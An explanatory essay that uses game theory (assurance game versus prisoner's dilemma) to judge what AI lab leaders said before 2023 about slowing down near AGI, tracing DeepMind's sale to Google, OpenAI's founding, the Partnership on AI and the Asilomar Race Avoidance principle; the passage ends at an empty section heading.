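# What AI lab leaders said before 2023 about slowing down or cooperating near AGI, and what they did later

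## Two games between rival labs, and what a public remark can show

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Before 2023, the leaders of several companies trying to build it said in interviews, on stage and in founding documents that they hoped to slow down, cooperate or be regulated as it drew near. Some said they would hold back if their rivals did. To predict from such a remark what the speaker will do, a listener needs to know how the speaker ranks the possible outcomes and what he expects his rivals to do. A remark can sound clear and still leave out both.

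### The labs and their leaders

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former computer game designer, has led it since. Legg was its chief scientist. Suleyman ran its applied work, moved to Google in 2019 and later joined Microsoft. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with its Google Brain team in 2023. The combined lab belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet.

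OpenAI began in San Francisco in December 2015. Its founders included Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator; Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX; Ilya Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher from Google; and Greg Brockman, former chief technology officer of the payments firm Stripe. Musk left the board in 2018. SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date* recounts that OpenAI started as a nonprofit and added a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise capital. In October 2025 the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control, and Microsoft held roughly 27 percent of the company just after the change.

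Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI before he and a group of colleagues left to start Anthropic in 2021. They worried that OpenAI was not on a path to develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering that valued the company at around $1.5 trillion. Its new shareholders have limited say because one special share lets a trust appoint most of the board and another, which Founder LLC was to hold, carries 50.1 percent of the votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

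The payoffs that matter in these games are those of whoever decides whether a lab slows down, so a leader's personal remark is limited evidence when someone else owns the lab. Hassabis may sincerely want to slow down, but Alphabet owns his lab and may rank the outcomes differently.

### One number apart

Suppose two labs are close to AGI. Each must choose whether to restrain (slow down for safety) or race (continue at full speed), without knowing the other's choice. The numbers below represent how good each outcome is for a lab, taking into account everything it cares about, including the risk of catastrophe. Lab A's number comes first in each cell.

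| Assurance game | Lab B restrains | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Lab A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A does better by restraining (a payoff of 4) than by racing (3). If B races, A does better by racing (2) than by restraining (0). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria, meaning that neither lab gains by changing course alone. Both labs prefer mutual restraint, but they can still end up racing.

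Game theorists also call this game a stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who need one another to catch a deer, though any of them may run off after a passing hare. In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Skyrms (2001) writes that what is rational for one hunter depends on his beliefs about what the other will choose. The word "assurance" goes back to the economist Amartya Sen, who described an "assurance problem" alongside a many-person prisoner's dilemma in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967). In *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, Hammond (2008) explains that the only thing players in the assurance problem lack is enough confidence that the others will cooperate.

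Now suppose racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner expects to take the whole market or decide what happens next.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Lab B restrains | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| Lab A races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

A now does better by racing, whatever B does. If B restrains, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by restraining. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by restraining. The same holds for B, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each if both had restrained. A promise from B to restrain does not help, even if A believes it, because A would still do better by racing.

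The two games differ in how they rank four payoffs: R when both labs restrain, T for racing alone, P when both race, and S for restraining alone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the order for the prisoner's dilemma is T > R > P > S, while in the stag hunt R is higher than both T and P, and S is again the lowest.

R is higher than P in both games, so a lab head who says he wishes everyone would slow down doesn't reveal which game he is in. He rules out only Deadlock, the ordering T > P > R > S, in which the labs prefer racing together to holding back together. Deadlock is a real possibility. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses Deadlock payoffs in every round (2.4, 2, 1 and 0.6), and mutual restraint becomes worthwhile only because unsafe play builds up a risk of ruin. Over the whole game, two players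 who are always safe earn 59 each. Two who are always unsafe each earn 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping ruin, so the safe pair does better once the chance of ruin passes about 13 percent.

The assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma differ in what a lab leader would do if his rival had really stopped and he could win by going on. He would stop too in the assurance game, where the payoff when both stop (R) is higher than the payoff for going on alone (T), but he would go on in the prisoner's dilemma, where T is higher.

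### How much trust restraint requires

In the assurance game the better choice depends on a probability. Let p be A's estimate of the chance that B restrains. Restraint then gives A an expected payoff of pR + (1 − p)S, and racing gives pT + (1 − p)P. Restraint is at least as good when

pR + (1 − p)S ≥ pT + (1 − p)P,

which rearranges to

p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S).

On the left is what A gains by matching a rival that restrains, on the right what A loses by holding back while the rival races, each weighted by its probability. If R is higher than T, solving for p gives the threshold belief, the lowest probability of the rival's restraint at which restraint is one's own better choice:

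p* = (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T)).

In the assurance game above, this is 2 / (2 + 1), or 2/3. A lab head who thinks his rival is 50 percent likely to show restraint expects a payoff of 2 from restraint and 2.5 from racing, so he races, even though he would sincerely prefer that both labs held back. If he thinks the likelihood is 80 percent, he expects 3.2 from restraint and 2.8 from racing, so he restrains. In the prisoner's dilemma, R − T is −1, and the inequality holds only if p is at least 2, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1.

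The line between the two games is less sharp than it looks in the tables. If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 3.9, the game is still an assurance game, but the threshold rises to about 95 percent. A lab head in that position could truthfully say that he would rather stop together than win alone, be 90 percent sure that his rival would stop, and still race. The threshold also depends on the payoff for restraining alone. If that payoff were 1 instead of 0, the threshold in the original assurance game would fall from 2/3 to 1/2.

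Which game a speaker thinks the labs are playing depends largely on how dangerous the speaker thinks AGI is. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* models a race in which whoever builds first either wins W or, with probability d, causes a catastrophe in which everyone loses D. If nobody builds, everyone gets 0, and if the race ends without catastrophe, the loser loses W. Racing alone is then worth (1 − d)W − dD, which drops below zero and makes the race an assurance game once d exceeds W / (W + D). That threshold is 50 percent if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, and 10 percent if it is nine times as bad.

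Those payoffs give a threshold belief of (1 − d)W / dD. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, someone who puts the risk at 10 percent would need to be certain that his rival will cooperate, while someone who puts it at 20 percent would need to be only about 44 percent sure. A lab head's public estimates of the danger are therefore evidence about which game he is playing, if we also know how much he wants to win. A reader of the post pointed out that the prize might look very large to an individual, because fast progress could decide whether he dies of old age or lives more or less indefinitely. The post also argues that the fear of losing to a bad rival never turns the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. That is correct for its model, but the fear widens the gap between P and S, so distrust of a rival's motives still raises the threshold.

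Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern when the race runs over time. Two firms keep adjusting their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate. As the leading firm gets further ahead of safety, the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits rises or stays the same, but never falls. The paper compares always racing with "pacing", in which tied firms let safety keep up. Only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low, only pacing is when it is high, and both are in between, as in the assurance game. The firms care about disaster only because it ends their profits, and pacing would be easier to sustain if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

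Repetition can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Skyrms takes a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and supposes that after each round there is a 60 percent chance of another. A player who cooperates until the other defects, and then never again, gets a total of 7.5 against someone who does the same, while a player who always defects gets 7 against that person. The result is a stag hunt, and its threshold is again 2/3. With these payoffs, the change requires the chance of another round to be above one half. That condition is hard to meet close to AGI, because a lab head who thinks that the first to build it settles the contest for good expects no later rounds in which to punish or reward anyone. The goodwill that kept rivals cooperating over published research may have little effect by then.

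### What a remark has to contain

A remark helps distinguish the two games only if it includes a ranking of outcomes, a condition, a trigger and a belief about rivals.

The ranking has to compare stopping together with winning alone, as in "I would rather stop with the others than get there first." A remark like "It would be good if we all took more time" leaves out winning alone.

When a speaker says he would stop "if others do," "others" could mean the one lab he regards as a serious competitor or every lab in the world, including Chinese ones. Each lab he adds makes the condition harder to meet. If he doesn't say which labs he means, he can always point to one that hasn't stopped.

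The trigger determines when a lab would slow down. "Near AGI" is not a fixed date, and the speakers did not all mean the same thing by AGI. Without an observable trigger, a lab can race in good conscience until it alone decides that AGI is near. Two labs with different triggers may both be sincere, and each may still see the other racing when it had planned to slow down.

A leader's belief that rivals will hold back has to reach the threshold. A leader who ranks mutual restraint first but is convinced that a competitor will never stop will behave just like one who wants to win no matter what. Chief executives have good reasons not to say publicly that they distrust a competitor, so this belief is probably what their public remarks most often leave out.

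An invented remark with all four parts might be: "Once our systems can do most of our own research, I would stop for a year if the other two leading labs did, even though I think we would win if we kept going. I also think it's more likely than not that they would stop." The speaker might still race, because "more likely than not" can mean a probability below two thirds. A lab head who intends to race could also say the same thing, since he loses nothing by saying it.

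Calls for regulation are an even poorer guide, because an outside rule helps in either game. Suppose a government fines any lab that races, taking more than 2 off its payoff. Racing then becomes the worse choice in both tables whatever the rival does, and each lab ends up with 4 instead of 2. A fine of 1.5 turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game with a threshold of 1/2, and it lowers the threshold in the original assurance game from 2/3 to 1/6. A lab head with either set of payoffs therefore has reason to ask for the fine. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist, reaches much the same conclusion from a formal model of the race. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's school of public policy, he says that companies asking for rules on the whole industry may have motives besides public spirit, since common limits relieve a firm of the pressure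 to cut safety to keep up. A leading company may also want rules that keep newcomers out.

The kind of rule a lab head asks for gives slightly more evidence of which game he is playing. Monitoring that reliably showed each lab that the other had slowed down would be enough in the assurance game, but without penalties it would achieve nothing in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. A lab head who asks only for monitoring is therefore behaving more like a player in the assurance game, though he may think penalties are politically out of reach.

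Racing does not refute a lab's conditional promise, because in both games a lab that expects its rival to race will race too. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) sets out the model behind the Chicago article. In this model, when enough firms compete, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. So a chief executive who warns of disaster and builds AGI anyway may be sincere.

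How a lab responds when a rival visibly slows down first would help show which game they are playing. When players in a stag hunt move in turn, rational players should have no difficulty cooperating, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because the first knows the second will follow. In a prisoner's dilemma played the same way, the first player never cooperates, foreseeing that the second would take advantage. A lab head who answered a competitor's real pause with his own would therefore have given better evidence than any interview. However, labs see each other's work only after a delay, and Fudenberg and Koh find that such a lag makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that speeds up can build a bigger lead before anyone responds.

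### Recordings, documents, court exhibits and memories

The sources for what these people said and thought vary in quality. A recorded talk or interview is the best source for wording, because anyone can check the sentence, the date and the question that prompted it. It is weaker evidence of what the speaker thought, since they are addressing an audience and may be trying to recruit staff, attract investors or reassure a legislator. Press quotations are less reliable than recordings because an editor may cut the condition from a remark to save space.

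Signed documents are as reliable as recordings for exact wording, and the people who write them have usually argued over the sentences before publishing them. In its 2018 Charter, for example, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI. But such a document records what a group could agree on, so it is weak evidence of how any one signatory would rank winning alone against stopping together.

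Private messages reach the public mostly through the courts. Musk's litigation against OpenAI, which he began in 2024, brought out emails the founders had sent one another years earlier. People write more frankly about a competitor when they don't expect to be quoted, so these messages are the best check on what a speaker believed about his rivals. But they can still mislead, because lawyers choose exhibits to win a case, and a founder who wants money or a job title from a colleague has reason to exaggerate the threat from another lab.

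Recollections that people give to biographers years later rank last as evidence. By then the speaker knows how the race went and has a reputation to protect, and often nobody else was present who could confirm the account. Such a memory can add a place or a date to something that better evidence already supports. If it is the only evidence that the speaker was once willing to slow down, it mainly shows how they now want others to see that period.

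## 2010 to 2015: from one careful project to two rival labs

In its first years DeepMind had no serious competitor, and Hassabis hoped it would never need to bargain with one. He wanted the best researchers on a single team, which would make AGI safe before releasing it. With no rival, that team could spend a year on a safety problem without worrying that someone else would build AGI first. Some sources call this arrangement a singleton.

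### The single-project hope

*The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), a biography of Hassabis, gives the fullest account of the idea. Hassabis imagined elite scientists working together at a secluded research centre. His models were the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs, and *Ender's Game*, a science fiction novel in which a gifted boy trains on a remote space station to fight an alien species.

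The hope for a single project depended on enough leading researchers joining that the rest no longer mattered, and on outsiders trusting whoever ran it. Hassabis could not arrange either by himself, and trust was always going to be hard to win. Mallaby told Axios, in *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, that the classic criticism of Hassabis is that he is consumed with winning the race and being the person who brings AI to the world. Anyone who shares that view will see the hope for a single project as a request that everyone else give up.

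Little of this was public at the time. In talks in the mid-2010s, Hassabis compared DeepMind to the Apollo programme, presenting it as a large, concentrated effort with one goal. That comparison did not convey his view that the existence of rival labs was a danger in itself. The account of that view comes from Mallaby's biography, so it rests largely on what people remembered after the race had begun. It is still better evidence than a memoir because, besides spending more than thirty hours with Hassabis, Mallaby drew on Suleyman, Hassabis's estranged co-founder, and Sutskever, a rival, neither of whom had much reason to protect Hassabis.

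Legg spoke more openly about the danger. In a 2011 written interview for the forum LessWrong, he ranked AI as his number one risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. He said the chance that badly built AI would wipe people out soon after reaching human level might be 5 percent or 50 percent, and that nobody had a good estimate. He thought too few people were worried, but he also feared that once large companies and governments started to worry, they might panic in secret and begin an arms race.

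Legg's range of risk estimates is too wide to show whether he thought a race would be an assurance game. In the simple model in which catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a race becomes an assurance game once the risk passes 10 percent, and his range runs from below 10 percent to far above it. His fear of an arms race is more informative, because it shows that four years before OpenAI existed, a DeepMind founder was already publicly pessimistic about how rivals would behave.

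### The terms of the sale to Google

DeepMind needed money and computing power, and in January 2014 it sold itself to Google. AIChief gives a reported price of between $400 million and $650 million. Musk, who had invested in DeepMind, had tried and failed to buy it himself.

The founders got Google to agree to two safety terms. Google would set up an ethics and safety board to ensure that nobody abused the technology, and it would ban military and intelligence uses of anything DeepMind made. Hassabis described both terms in a January 2015 interview with the journalist Steven Levy, when he said that the board was only just being formed.

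Neither term required anyone to slow down. The military ban limited what Google could do with finished technology, and the board would have let other people oversee one lab. Neither covered what DeepMind should do as AGI approached or if a competitor appeared. Outsiders also had no way to check whether Google was keeping its promises. Three years after the sale, the Guardian published an article titled *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* DeepMind's founders were also dissatisfied, and later spent years negotiating with Google for more independence.

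After the sale, outside researchers and investors who wanted one careful team to build AGI had to accept that Google would own it and that Larry Page, Google's co-founder and its chief executive at the time, would make the final decisions.

### Musk and Altman call for regulation

Musk made his first widely reported call for regulation on 24 October 2014, while answering an audience question at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) and a transcript by CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, have the same key wording. Musk said he was coming round to the idea of "some regulatory oversight", perhaps by both national and international bodies, so that "we don't do something very foolish". He also said AI was probably the biggest existential threat and compared building it to summoning a demon.

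He did not say what a regulator should do, to whom, or when. He was also not yet running an AI lab, so a rule would have had little effect on him. According to Silicon UK, he described his AI investments at the same event as a way of "keeping an eye on what's going on" and said he didn't expect commercial products from them.

A few months later, Altman went into far more detail in two blog essays about superhuman machine intelligence, or SMI. This is a more demanding idea than AGI because it means a machine that surpasses people. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* he called its development "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He wrote that such a machine might get rid of people without hating them, because they were using resources it needed for some unrelated goal, much as people wash bacteria off their hands.

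The second essay came out in the first week of March 2015, going by the date of Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015). "The US government, and all other governments, should regulate the development of SMI," wrote Altman, in *Machine intelligence, part 2*. He thought that the United States would need a new agency, because the government had lost the trust of the technology industry. He proposed five measures:

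1. Regulators should watch progress. They would look around the world for groups that were training such a system or already getting help from one. Companies would show them from time to time what their systems could do, without having to reveal how.
2. Companies should follow safety rules during development. Past "a certain checkpoint", for example, they might have to work only on computers cut off from any network, have a person intervene before each round of self-improvement, and let outsiders review parts of the code.
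3. The first SMI should have built-in rules. It must not harm humanity, and it should detect other SMI projects without acting against them. Otherwise it should have no effect on the world.
4. Governments should give generous research funding to groups that complied, especially those working on safety.
5. Governments should provide a longer-term framework for living alongside SMI, perhaps through some merger of humans and machines.

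He admitted that nobody knew how to implement the third measure. He also doubted that the second would stop anything except accidents, since people would always be the weak point. He expected most companies to comply because investors and large firms don't like breaking major laws.

Altman wrote that regulation should ideally hold back the "bad guys" while speeding up the "good guys". The safety rules would slow every developer somewhat, but he wanted them to cause "minimal drag on innovation", and the funding would help developers who complied move faster. He also assured readers that a little regulation would not make American companies lose their lead.

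In the tables for two labs, that is the cell where the careful lab races and the careless one holds back. Anyone who expects to count as careful would find this outcome attractive. Altman never compared it with one in which the careful labs also stop, so the essay doesn't show whether he would have given up a winning position for safety. Of these early remarks, the checkpoint came closest to an observable trigger, but he didn't say where it should be.

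At the end he thanked several people for reading drafts, "especially Dario". Dario Amodei, who later became head of Anthropic, was then a researcher at the Chinese company Baidu.

### What Altman wrote to Musk

On 25 May 2015, less than three months after the second essay, Altman emailed Musk with a different proposal. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes the email in its compilation of messages that came out through Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's response to it. Altman wrote that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first".

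He asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". He thought it could recruit many of the fifty or so best people. Some kind of nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, while the researchers would earn what they might at a successful start-up. He added that they would obviously "comply with/aggressively support all regulation". Musk replied two hours later, "Probably worth a conversation".

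Altman and Hassabis both took the Manhattan Project as their model, but Altman wanted to create a second project because he didn't want Hassabis's to win.

Altman's private words on regulation match the essay. The email also gives his belief about his rivals, which public remarks usually leave out. If nobody can stop AI, the chance that Google would hold back is close to zero, and a lab that believes this does better by racing in both the assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma. So Altman could have sent the same email even if he preferred mutual restraint to winning. But he hadn't tested his belief, and he did not suggest asking Google or DeepMind what they would do if others held back, although DeepMind's leaders had worried publicly about a race.

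A month later, on 24 June, Altman proposed a lab whose mission would be "to create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". It would start with seven to ten people. When the right use of the technology was unclear, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

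The June email also mentions a letter on regulation. Musk's 2024 complaint, which HackerNoon reprinted, says that Altman had approached him in early March about an open letter urging the US government to regulate AI. The complaint presents this as the start of a deception, an interpretation that serves Musk's case. But the email confirms that such a letter was under discussion. Altman proposed getting the lab going first, then releasing the letter with a message about the constraints the world needed.

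Altman's decision to wait is hard to explain if he thought regulation was urgent, because a new competitor would make the race worse before any rule could slow it. But he expected more people to support the letter after it came out, and people may listen to the head of a lab more than to a blogger. The email doesn't settle whether the lab or regulation mattered more to him, but it does show that he chose to start the lab before releasing the letter.

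### The meeting at SpaceX

In August 2015, the safety board that DeepMind had secured in the sale met at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026) lists Page, Hassabis, Google chairman Eric Schmidt, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Musk, whom Page had agreed to include.

DeepMind's leaders told the group about their plans. In effect, they were offering a powerful critic and a wealthy investor a share in overseeing one project, hoping this would satisfy them. This was the most practical form that the hope for a single project took. It was also the only known time that the people who would soon lead or fund the two rival labs discussed safety as members of one body.

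The board did not meet again. Musk concluded that it was "basically bullshit", according to R&D World. He may have been right that a board whose members Google could remove at will had no power to stop the company from doing anything. But he had agreed to Altman's plan for a rival lab several weeks before he met with DeepMind, so he was hardly a neutral judge of whether oversight could work.

### OpenAI's launch

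Over the autumn Altman and Musk discussed how to restrain their own lab. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes an October email in which Altman proposed a safety board that would act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, with himself and Musk as its first members. In November he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might threaten humanity's safety. This promise of restraint did not depend on what Google did, but it covered only release, so the lab could have kept it while developing AGI as fast as possible.

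OpenAI announced itself on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research company, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs. Its backers had committed $1 billion, but it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years. OpenAI (2015) said that nobody could predict when human-level AI would come within reach, but that when it did, the world would need a leading research institution that could put "a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". OpenAI hoped to become that institution.

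In its announcement, OpenAI said it would encourage its researchers to publish, would share any patents with the world and would "freely collaborate with others across many institutions". It also expected to work with companies on research and on deploying new technologies. These plans concerned sharing knowledge, not slowing down. OpenAI said it wanted to be a leader when AGI was close, but it did not offer to slow down if other labs did or to coordinate with them at that point. It also did not call for regulation, although Altman had told Musk he would aggressively support it.

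The founders' emails show how much they were thinking about recruitment. Brockman told Musk in November that he wanted the lab to enter the field "as a neutral group, looking to collaborate widely", and to turn the conversation towards humanity winning rather than any one company. In the next sentence he wrote that this was also the best way to become a leading research institution. Three days before the launch, Musk wrote that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". Brockman may well have believed in collaboration, but promising it required little sacrifice and appealed to the researchers he wanted to hire. The promise is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do once collaboration required a large sacrifice.

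By Altman's account, DeepMind treated OpenAI as a rival. On the morning of OpenAI's launch, he told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make huge counteroffers to everyone at OpenAI the next day "to try to kill it", and that its people were cornering recruits at NIPS, the field's main conference. That afternoon, Musk congratulated the team but warned that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin". Altman's account was second-hand and came from only one side, but OpenAI acted on it. The day after the launch, it raised each founding researcher's salary by $100,000 and asked them all to promise to ignore counteroffers.

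### A breach of trust, or a fear of one company

Hassabis saw OpenAI's founding as a betrayal. Mallaby writes that Hassabis had invited Musk and Hoffman to the SpaceX meeting in good faith, and that they listened to DeepMind's plans and then used what they had heard against him. Four months after the meeting, both were among OpenAI's donors, as was Peter Thiel, who had backed DeepMind at its start. For those who believed in a single project, OpenAI's founding made it impossible.

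The dates support only part of this account. Musk cannot have got the idea of a rival lab at the SpaceX meeting, because he had already agreed to Altman's plan in June. But that agreement makes his attendance look worse if he didn't mention the plan, as Hassabis's anger suggests. The case against Hoffman is weaker. He is not on Altman's June list of people who might govern the lab, and he may have decided to give money only later. The claim that the founders used what they learned at the meeting depends on a biography published more than ten years afterwards, and nothing in the 2015 emails shows them doing so.

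Musk said the greater danger was one company controlling AI. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* quotes him as saying at OpenAI's launch that the best defence was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI", so that no small group would have its power to themselves. In November 2015 he had privately suggested the name "Freemind" because it conveyed the opposite of what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach".

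Musk has since traced his fear to Page. In an interview reported by Fortune (2023), he said that Google had perhaps two-thirds of the world's AI researchers after buying DeepMind, and that Page did not care about safety and had called him a "speciesist" for siding with humans. He repeated the story under oath in April 2026 and, according to Fortune (2026), said OpenAI existed because of that insult. By then he was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission, so it helped his case to say that it had been founded for noble reasons. The 2023 interview is somewhat better evidence because it came before the lawsuit. Satya Nadella, whose company Microsoft was a defendant, supported Musk's description of Google's strength, agreeing in pre-trial testimony that Google had been by far the dominant player in machine learning around 2015, PC Gamer reports.

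A fear like this makes restraint harder to choose, even for someone who prefers it. In the assurance game with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, a lab does better by holding back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too. Suppose that, for Musk, holding back while Google raced ahead had a payoff of −6 instead of 0. He would then have needed to be about 89 percent sure that Google would hold back, even though he thought the man in charge of Google was indifferent to whether humanity survived.

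The fear seems to have been real, but it was at least partly about who would be in control. Musk had tried to buy DeepMind himself, and it's hard to see how his owning it would have been less of a one-ring approach. The plan he accepted in June gave five people, including him, the final say over the technology. The story about Page also doesn't explain Altman's part. Altman made the first proposal for the lab that appears in the released emails, and he gave no reason in it for distrusting Google.

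The two accounts of OpenAI's founding are compatible, because Musk and Altman could have sincerely feared Google and also treated Hassabis badly. Whichever matters more, Hassabis now had good reason to doubt assurances from OpenAI's founders, who had already decided not to rely on his.

The public case for OpenAI as a safeguard relied on openness, but its founders soon qualified their commitment to openness in private. On 2 January 2016 Hassabis emailed Musk to say that open-sourcing AI would not magically solve the safety problem and might increase the danger. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues, and Sutskever replied that as they got closer to building AI "it will make sense to start being less open". He wrote that the "open" in the name meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed. He added that sharing the science was the right strategy for the time being, at least for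 recruiting, and Musk answered his email with "Yup".

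## 2016 to 2017: shared principles against racing, and distrust in private

On 28 September 2016, Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, Google and Google's subsidiary DeepMind launched the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit where they could discuss AI together. The rivalry between DeepMind and OpenAI was then less than a year old. In January 2017, leaders from DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook met at a conference in California that produced a principle against racing. In private, some of OpenAI's founders worried that a rival, or one of their own colleagues, might use AGI to become a dictator.

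### The Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI aimed to "advance public understanding" of AI and work out best practices (Parloff, 2016, *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*). Its co-chairs were Suleyman of DeepMind and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft (Conn, 2016, *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe*). Suleyman wrote that it would break down barriers between the companies' AI teams (Suleyman, 2016, *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*). Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, was also a founding member.

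OpenAI was not a founder of the Partnership on AI, but Statt reported in *Facebook, Google, and Microsoft team up to pacify fears about AI* that talks with it had begun by the launch. The Partnership added six board members from nonprofits in 2017, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, which also counts Apple as a sixth founding company. One of the new board members was Dario Amodei, who was then at OpenAI. DeepMind and OpenAI therefore had a forum where they could have discussed slowing down.

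The Partnership on AI did not oblige its members to slow down. Its *Tenets* contain eight commitments, including to protect privacy, try to make AI systems understandable, oppose uses that violate human rights, and work to ensure that the technology is robust and operates "within secure constraints". The eighth commits members to building "a culture of cooperation, trust, and openness" among scientists and engineers.

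None of the eight tenets limits how fast members develop AI, so a company could follow all of them while building AGI as fast as its budget allowed. They also don't cover what a member should do if it came close to AGI, or how the others would find out. The companies probably weren't avoiding the subject, since the tenets deal mostly with problems that existing products already caused, and few people at these companies expected AGI soon. Still, their willingness to talk through the Partnership isn't evidence that they were willing to slow down.

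The founders also said the group would not lobby governments for the moment, according to eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership*. A joint request for binding rules would have been more informative than the tenets, because several competitors would have been asking for the same limit on themselves.

### The Race Avoidance principle

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from new technology, organised the conference at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, from 5 to 8 January 2017. Biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA, after researchers had voluntarily paused some of their experiments.

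Nearly everyone involved in the 2015 split attended the Beneficial AI conference in 2017. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman, Altman, Amodei and Musk as speakers, and Page, Hoffman and Sutskever among the other attendees. Legg and Amodei sat on the same panel about technical safety research, and Altman discussed law with Kent Walker of Google.

The organisers posted videos only with each speaker's approval and discouraged detailed accounts of who said what, according to Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017). The surviving remarks are therefore ones the speakers were willing to let competitors, employees and investors hear. Participants may have spoken more frankly in private, and those conversations would be better evidence of what they thought.

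The conference's organisers kept only the 23 principles that at least 90 percent of participants supported. One of them, titled Race Avoidance, reads in full: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner cutting on safety standards" (Conn, 2017, *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*).

*Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI* lists Hassabis, Musk, Sutskever and LeCun among the signatories of the Asilomar principles. According to an early count on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* page, 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others had signed. Those totals later reached 1,797 and 3,923.

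The principle doesn't define when cooperation becomes urgent or what counts as cutting corners, and it sets no penalty and names no one to enforce it. In 2017 there were no agreed safety standards for AGI, so it was hard to say what would fall below them. The principle also asks labs to avoid cutting corners, not to slow down, so two labs could race at full speed and both claim to have kept it, as long as each thought its own safety work was good enough.

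Two other principles went a little further. One required "strict safety and control measures" for systems that improve or copy themselves in a way that could lead to rapid growth. This at least identified a kind of system that people could watch for, much as Altman's checkpoint had in 2015. The other called for developers to build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity "rather than one state or organization". Hassabis and Musk could both sign this principle while each suspected that the other's lab would violate it.

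Principles that need 90 percent support from a room of competitors, academics and philosophers tend to be vague, but these may still have been useful as a start. Several experts Conn interviewed about Race Avoidance that summer were doubtful. Susan Craw, a professor of AI, thought it would be hard to police "except, I suppose, by people accepting the principle". The philosopher Susan Schneider said some countries and corporations had a stake in secrecy. Patrick Lin, another philosopher, thought researchers would need a shared culture before they could cooperate.

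Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist, gave Conn a simpler explanation of racing, which was selfishness. He said the only reason to race at the expense of safety is the belief that the benefits will go disproportionately to you. That describes the prisoner's dilemma, where each lab would rather win alone than have everyone stop. It leaves out the fear of being the only one to hold back, which keeps labs racing in an assurance game. A principle that shames labs for selfishness doesn't help those that race out of this fear, because they need some way to see what the others are doing.

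GoodAI, a small Prague company that was also trying to build AGI, held a workshop in Tokyo on 13 October 2017 on how to avoid the pitfalls of a race. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership describe its plan to open a public competition the following January for ideas on avoiding a race. They thought that people were a greater risk than AI itself for the time being, and that alarming media coverage would damage the discussion. GoodAI was not one of the leading labs, so its interest in restraint did not show what those labs would do.

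### Hassabis imagines three years of checking

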